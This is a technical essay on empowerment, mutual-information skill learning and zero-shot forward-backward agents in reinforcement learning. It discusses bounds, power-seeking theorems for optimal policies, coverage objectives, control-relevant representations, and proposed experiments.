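Ji and colleagues prove that states with high potential empowerment are central in a precise sense. The occupancy measures that an agent can produce from a given start state form a convex set. The distribution at its centre is the one whose largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from any point in the set is as small as possible, and that divergence equals the start state's potential empowerment. Under the central distribution for H, the agent spends 32% of its time in H and 23% in each other state.

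Centrality here depends on what the agent can do as well as where it is. In one grid, the agent can enter some cells only if it carries a key. A policy that uses potential empowerment as its reward first fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room.

### Skill learning produces similar policy families

Mutual-information skill learning trains a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ so that different values of $z$, called skills, lead to distinguishable behaviour. DIAYN (Eysenbach et al., 2018) is a well-known example. Like VISR, it trains a network to predict $z$ from the visited states and a policy that makes $z$ easy to predict. This raises effective empowerment for a fixed start.

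METRA, a 2024 method by Park, Rybkin and Levine, was meant to replace mutual information with a different measure of dependence. It learns features by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(s')-\varphi(s))^\top z\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)\rVert^2 \le 1,$$

for consecutive states $s$ and $s'$, and rewards each policy with $(\varphi(s')-\varphi(s))^\top z$. HILP uses the same reward, so METRA's policies have the same form as those of a zero-shot agent.

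Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA still approximately maximises mutual information. In practice, METRA enforces the limit on feature changes only on average, and with this weaker limit its feature objective is close to a standard lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. Their method, contrastive successor features, optimises that bound directly, then trains the policy in the same way as universal successor features. It performed about as well as METRA across their tests.

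In one ablation, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues showed that maximising mutual information was not enough by itself. One part of the bound on mutual information rewards the agent for moving in the direction $z$, and the other penalises movements that would also fit many other skills. METRA leaves the second part out of its policy reward. When the researchers put it back for a simulated four-legged robot, so that the policy maximised the whole bound, their method failed to discover skills. Wide coverage therefore depended on changing the objective, much as online zero-shot agents needed an added exploration rule.

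A zero-shot agent can have high effective empowerment even though its training objective doesn't include it. In the four-state environment, an exact agent with a randomly directed task vector is equally likely to go from H to each of the four states and stay there. Its effective empowerment is 1.63 bits, which matches the potential empowerment of H to three decimal places. The best agent with one feature, which compares only A and D, has 0.9 bits. So in this environment, an agent trained for all rewards uses almost all the control available from H, provided its representation is large enough.

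However, the two kinds of training do not always lead to the same family of policies. Ji and colleagues extend a 2022 result by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine to prove that every skill in an optimal set is an extreme policy, meaning that its occupancy measure is not a mixture of others. Every reward also has an optimal policy that is extreme, but an optimal skill set may leave out some extreme policies.

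For example, suppose a start state has four actions, each of which leads to one of three states X, Y and Z, where the agent then remains. Each of the first three actions leads to a different one of these states 80% of the time, and to each of the other two 10% of the time. The fourth leads to X 47% of the time, to Y 47% and to Z 6%. Ignoring the time in the start state, the skill set with the highest mutual information uses the first three actions equally and never the fourth, because the fourth's outcome gives less information about which action the agent took (0.32 bits, compared with 0.66 for each of the others). But if Z has a reward of −1 and the other states 0, the fourth action is the best.

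A zero-shot agent has to keep the policy that takes this fourth action, and its effective empowerment falls below the maximum whenever it uses that policy. Training for all rewards and training for distinguishable skills therefore give the same result in the first example, where every useful policy is also easy to recognise, but not in the second.

### What empowerment guarantees when a reward arrives

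An agent with many distinguishable policies should be able to do well on many rewards. Salge and colleagues called a version of this idea the AI Empowerment Hypothesis in 2014. Ji and colleagues prove part of it for finite environments. They draw the rewards from Ollivier's white-noise prior, with a reference distribution such as the uniform one in place of the data distribution. If $J(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the agent picks its best skill for the reward, scaled by $1-\gamma$, then

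$$J(s) \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid S_0=s)}{c\,\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c\approx 0.8,$$

with the mutual information in natural units, in which one bit is 0.69.

The proof compares a single skill with the average of all the skills. The agent can always do at least as well as the better of the two. Both have a mean return of zero over random rewards, so the expected return of the better one is half the expected gap between their returns. This gap grows with the distance between the two occupancy measures. The proof then shows that the mutual information can be large only if these distances are large.

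A large enough zero-shot agent has an optimal policy for every reward, so it does at least as well as any skill set, and the bound applies to it with potential empowerment on the right-hand side. On the unscaled measure, the bound guarantees a return of 5.6 for H, where the actual return is 18.5, and 4.9 for A and B, where it is 17.3. For D, both are 0. The bound is therefore loose, but it gives the right order of states.

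In small test environments, Ji and colleagues found that the bound tightened as actions controlled the outcome more reliably and loosened as the number of possible target states grew. They say the bound does not rank states, and they give an example in which the more empowered state is worse to be in.

The environment with X, Y and Z can also show this. Suppose it has another state from which the agent can move with certainty to either of two absorbing states. The state with two certain options has 1 bit of empowerment, while the start state, whose three actions each succeed 80% of the time, has 0.66 bits. If all rewards are independent with a variance of 1, the better of the two certain options is worth 0.56 per step on average, and the best of the three start-state actions is worth 0.59. Empowerment is therefore higher in the state with more reliable outcomes, but expected return is higher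 in the state with more outcomes to choose from.

(Ji and colleagues use a success rate of 77%. Their version also gives the rewards a higher variance where there are three targets. If the variances were equal, the state with two targets would still be slightly better, at 0.56 to 0.55.)

The link is even weaker in continuous environments. Ji and colleagues construct one with $K$ skills, each leading to a different point inside a tiny region. A precise observer can tell the points apart, so the mutual information is $\gamma\log K$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases. But if the reward changes gradually with position, all the skills earn nearly the same. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,024 target points within a millimetre of a common centre, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment. Yet if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the average reward per step differs between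 skills by less than 0.002. Most rewards that people write for robots change gradually, so empowerment can be high because of distinctions that no likely reward depends on.

Their third counterexample concerns the prior. If rewards vary more in some directions than in others, the bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance. A prior can have the same total variance but place all of it where no skill makes a difference. In the four-state environment, for example, a prior could always assign equal rewards to all states. Knowing the reward would then be worth nothing in any state, whatever its empowerment.

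### When the reward arrives late

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) shows that, under symmetry conditions on the environment and with an uncertain reward function, optimal agents tend to prefer states and actions with many future options. The four-state environment gives a sense of why. Suppose the rewards in the states are drawn independently from one distribution, and the discount factor is close to 1, so that time spent travelling barely reduces the return. An agent in A should then stay there for only a quarter of reward functions, those in which A is the best state, and return to H for the other three quarters.

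This statement is about how many rewards make an action optimal. When an agent goes through H, it does so because the way to its preferred state runs through H. An agent that knows its reward gains nothing from options it will not use. If D has the highest reward, an optimal agent goes to D and permanently gives up all its options.

Options are worth something to an agent that must act before it knows its reward. Ji and colleagues put the question as where an agent should go if it will soon have to solve a task that nobody has specified yet. Suppose the agent is in H, takes one step, and only then receives a reward function. The rewards follow the white-noise prior with equal data coverage, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The agent's best first step maximises

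$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\,r(s_0) + \gamma \max_\pi V^\pi_r(s_1)\Big].$$

The maximum over policies is inside the average over rewards because the agent chooses its policy after seeing the reward. If it had to choose beforehand, the maximum would be outside the average, and every policy would have an expected return of 0.

| First step from H | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Stay in H | 16.7 |
| Go to A or B | 15.6 |
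| Go to D | 0 |
| Follow a random task vector | 12.0 |

From H, the agent can still go to the best of the four states, so waiting there only delays it by one step (16.7 is 0.9 times 18.5). From D, it can only get D's reward, which averages 0. An exact zero-shot agent that follows a random task vector while it waits goes to D a quarter of the time, so it loses more than a quarter of the reward it could have earned.

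The states again rank in the order of their potential empowerment, but this depends on the prior. If the reward in D averages 5 and the rewards in the other states average 0, with the same spread as before, going to D at once earns 45, compared with about 41 for waiting in H.

Zero-shot training does not include this situation. In Ollivier's zero-shot loss and in the forward-backward construction, the agent has the task vector from the first step of every episode, and its starting state comes from a fixed distribution that it does not choose. The expected return is higher from H than from D, but no policy is rewarded for moving to H before the reward is known, because every policy already has the task vector when it acts. Training for all rewards therefore produces an agent that would do well if it were in H when the reward arrived, but does not train it to go there in advance.

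A zero-shot agent can still be directed to seek states with many options by giving it a reward for doing so. The potential empowerment of each state can serve as this reward, with values of 1.63 in H, 1.42 in A and B, and 0 in D. An exact zero-shot agent given this reward returns from A or B to H and stays there. Ji and colleagues call this a potential empowerment policy. They could compute it because their grids are small enough to find the potential empowerment of every state, but they say that no method yet maximises potential empowerment at scale in continuous, high-dimensional environments.

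### Even coverage is not the aim of any ordinary reward

A related claim is that an agent trained for all rewards should be good at covering its environment evenly. Its policies can do this together, since different task vectors lead to different places, but a single policy may not be able to.

Suppose the agent in H should divide its discounted time equally among the four states. One policy achieves this exactly by staying in H with probability 2/3, moving to each of the other states with probability 1/9, and staying in any other state it reaches. This policy is a mixture of four simpler ones, each of which goes to one state and stays there. For any additive reward, a mixture earns a weighted average of what its parts earn, so it can be optimal only if all four parts are equally good. Here that requires the same reward in every state, which makes every policy optimal. No reward function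 therefore favours even coverage over all other behaviour, so forward-backward training gives the agent no incentive to learn it.

The randomness bonus in the soft forward-backward representations of Bagatella and colleagues is meant for objectives of this kind. A separate network $Q_{\mathcal H}$ estimates how much randomness each policy will produce in future, and the policy chooses actions with probability proportional to

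$$\exp\!\left(\frac{F(s,a,z)^\top z}{1-\lVert z\rVert} + Q_{\mathcal H}(s,a,z)\right).$$

Task vectors now come from inside a ball of radius 1, whereas forward-backward agents usually draw them from the surface of a sphere. The direction of the task vector $z$ still encodes a reward, and its length controls how strongly the policy pursues that reward. At the centre, the policy only maximises randomness. Near the surface, it is almost deterministic and behaves like an ordinary forward-backward policy.

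For an ordinary reward, the agent computes $z$ as before, but for even coverage it has to search for $z$. In their main experiments, Bagatella and colleagues drew 1,024 task vectors, estimated the occupancy measure of each policy without running it, scored the estimates on the objective, and chose the vector with the best score. They estimated occupancy in two ways, by reweighting the stored states by $F^\top B$ and by training an additional flow model to generate states that the policy would visit.

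They first tested the method in a small environment where the agent's first action determines the position it then stays in for ever. The table shows some of the scores. The best were close to 1, and the last row averages the scores for all seven objectives they tested.

| Objective | Forward-backward | Forward-backward, flow model | Soft | Soft, flow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
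| Imitating a random agent | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Even coverage | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

With even coverage, a better occupancy model did not help the ordinary agent, as one would expect if its family contains no suitable policy. The soft agent's family did contain one, but the agent found it reliably only with the flow model. The constrained result varied widely across the three seeds (0.65 ± 0.52).

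On simulated robots, the gains in coverage were smaller. The entropy of the states visited, which is highest for even coverage, rose from 12.6 to 14.0 for the walker and from 13.4 to 14.4 for the quadruped. In the maze, the difference was within the margin of error. The entropy of states and actions together rose much more, from 9.9 to 18.0 for the walker, but random actions raise that measure directly. On ordinary rewards, the soft agent with little randomness performed as well as or better than the forward-backward agent. The proof that the soft family is rich enough assumes an exact representation, and Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that a practical agent will learn a narrower set.

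### What an empowerment-trained representation leaves out

Training for distinguishable skills also produces a representation, because the network that predicts the skill has to encode its input states. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study what information such a representation keeps. The network predicts which skill the agent was following from an encoding of the starting state and an encoding of the later state. They call these the forward and backward representations, but they are not the $F$ and $B$ of forward-backward training, which reproduce a successor measure.

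The analysis divides the state variables into three types: those the agent can influence; those it cannot influence but that affect what it can do, such as a timer that opens and closes a door; and those with no connection to its actions, such as the lamp beside the ring of cells.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one empowerment-maximising set of policies ignores the unconnected variables. The agent's choice of skill does not affect the lamp, so the lamp's later state carries no information about the skill. Reacting to the lamp does not help the agent reach a wider range of outcomes either. If the policies and encodings also contain no unnecessary information, both encodings ignore the lamp. They keep the door timer, which the agent cannot control, where it changes which skills the agent can carry out. So empowerment training filters out variables that are irrelevant to control,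 but not every variable the agent cannot control.

The two encodings together can also fail to distinguish states that matter for control, as Bastankhah and colleagues show for some environments. The encodings are guaranteed to keep all the relevant information if the agent's skills run for a fixed number of steps, the relevant variables change deterministically, and any two values of those variables can be reached from some common starting state.

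Bastankhah and colleagues tested METRA in a maze, on a simulated four-legged robot and in a kitchen simulator with images. They added random noise, which the agent could not affect, to each state. The learned representation varied at least about 1,000 times more with the real state variables than with the noise. An agent that learned a task from the frozen representation earned more reward than one that learned from the noisy states. In the maze, the representation still excluded the noise when they made the networks much larger, so the effect there did not depend on limited network capacity.

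A zero-shot agent trained on recorded data may lack this property for two reasons. The first is the loss. Forward-backward training has to reproduce the density of every later state, and the lamp is part of the state, so it can use up a dimension, as in the ring example. The skill-guessing network, by contrast, only has to tell policies apart, and the lamp doesn't help with that.

The other reason is the data. Suppose whoever recorded the transitions went from H to A when a lamp was on and to B when it was off. The lamp then predicts the recorded behaviour perfectly, so features that describe that behaviour will include it, although it has no effect on what the agent can do. Forward-backward training is less exposed to this because it uses its own policies for the next action, but it still models densities relative to the data. If A appears in the data mostly with the lamp on, the density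 of "A with the lamp off" has to be scaled up, and the backward representation $B$ must encode the lamp to get this right.

An agent that collects its own experience can break the link, because it goes to A whether the lamp is on or off. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to causal inference, where an experimenter intervenes to rule out a coincidence. They tested AC-State, a method that learns features by predicting the actions between recorded states, and found that its features included noise when the data-collecting policy partly reacted to the noise.

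Their result also shows that a representation of how the agent reaches a state need not reflect what the agent can do next. Suppose the agent arrives beside a door that is open or locked at random. It reaches both states in the same way, so the backward encoding represents them alike, although the open door gives the agent far more options. The backward function of a forward-backward agent has a similar tendency.

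### How to test each claim

A family of policies can use much of the control that a state allows even if none of its policies steers the agent toward states that allow a lot of control. Experiments therefore have to test separately whether the policies use the available control and whether they steer toward states with more of it. None of the published experiments described so far does this with a zero-shot agent.

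A small grid is enough to test the family. Ji and colleagues estimate potential empowerment by drawing many random rewards, finding the best occupancy measure for each, and computing which mixture of these carries the most information. One could train forward-backward agents on the same grid, with equal data for every state and several values of $d$. Running each agent from every cell with random task vectors would give its effective empowerment, which one could divide by the potential empowerment. If training for all rewards favoured states with many options, this ratio would be higher in the middle of the grid and at doorways than in corners. If the ratio were the same everywhere, differences in effective empowerment would reflect only what each state offers.

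The late-reward calculation suggests a test for single policies. The ordinary agent would act for some steps under its designers' default before receiving a reward function. One could also train a second agent with a blank task vector for the first few steps of each episode, so that its training favours waiting in a good place. This second agent should learn to stay in states like H. If the ordinary agent also did so, even when the data covered all states equally and its default could not explain the behaviour, this would be evidence for a preference that the zero-shot objective does not predict. The difference would be clearest in an environment with a trap such as D, because an agent loses little by waiting in the wrong place in a grid where every move can be undone.

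A test of the representation has to separate how many options a state offers from how much time policies spend there. D is useful for this because many policies end up there although it has no empowerment. With equal data coverage, one could take each state in turn, regress a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere on the learned features, and record the error. D should be among the best-described states if errors are smallest where policies spend the most time, and among the worst if they are smallest where the agent has the most control. Testing the lamp would require two datasets with the same coverage, one in which the recorded agent reacts to the lamp and one in which it doesn't. Training a forward-backward agent and a skill-learning method's features on both would show how much of the lamp's influence comes from the loss and how much from the way the data were collected.
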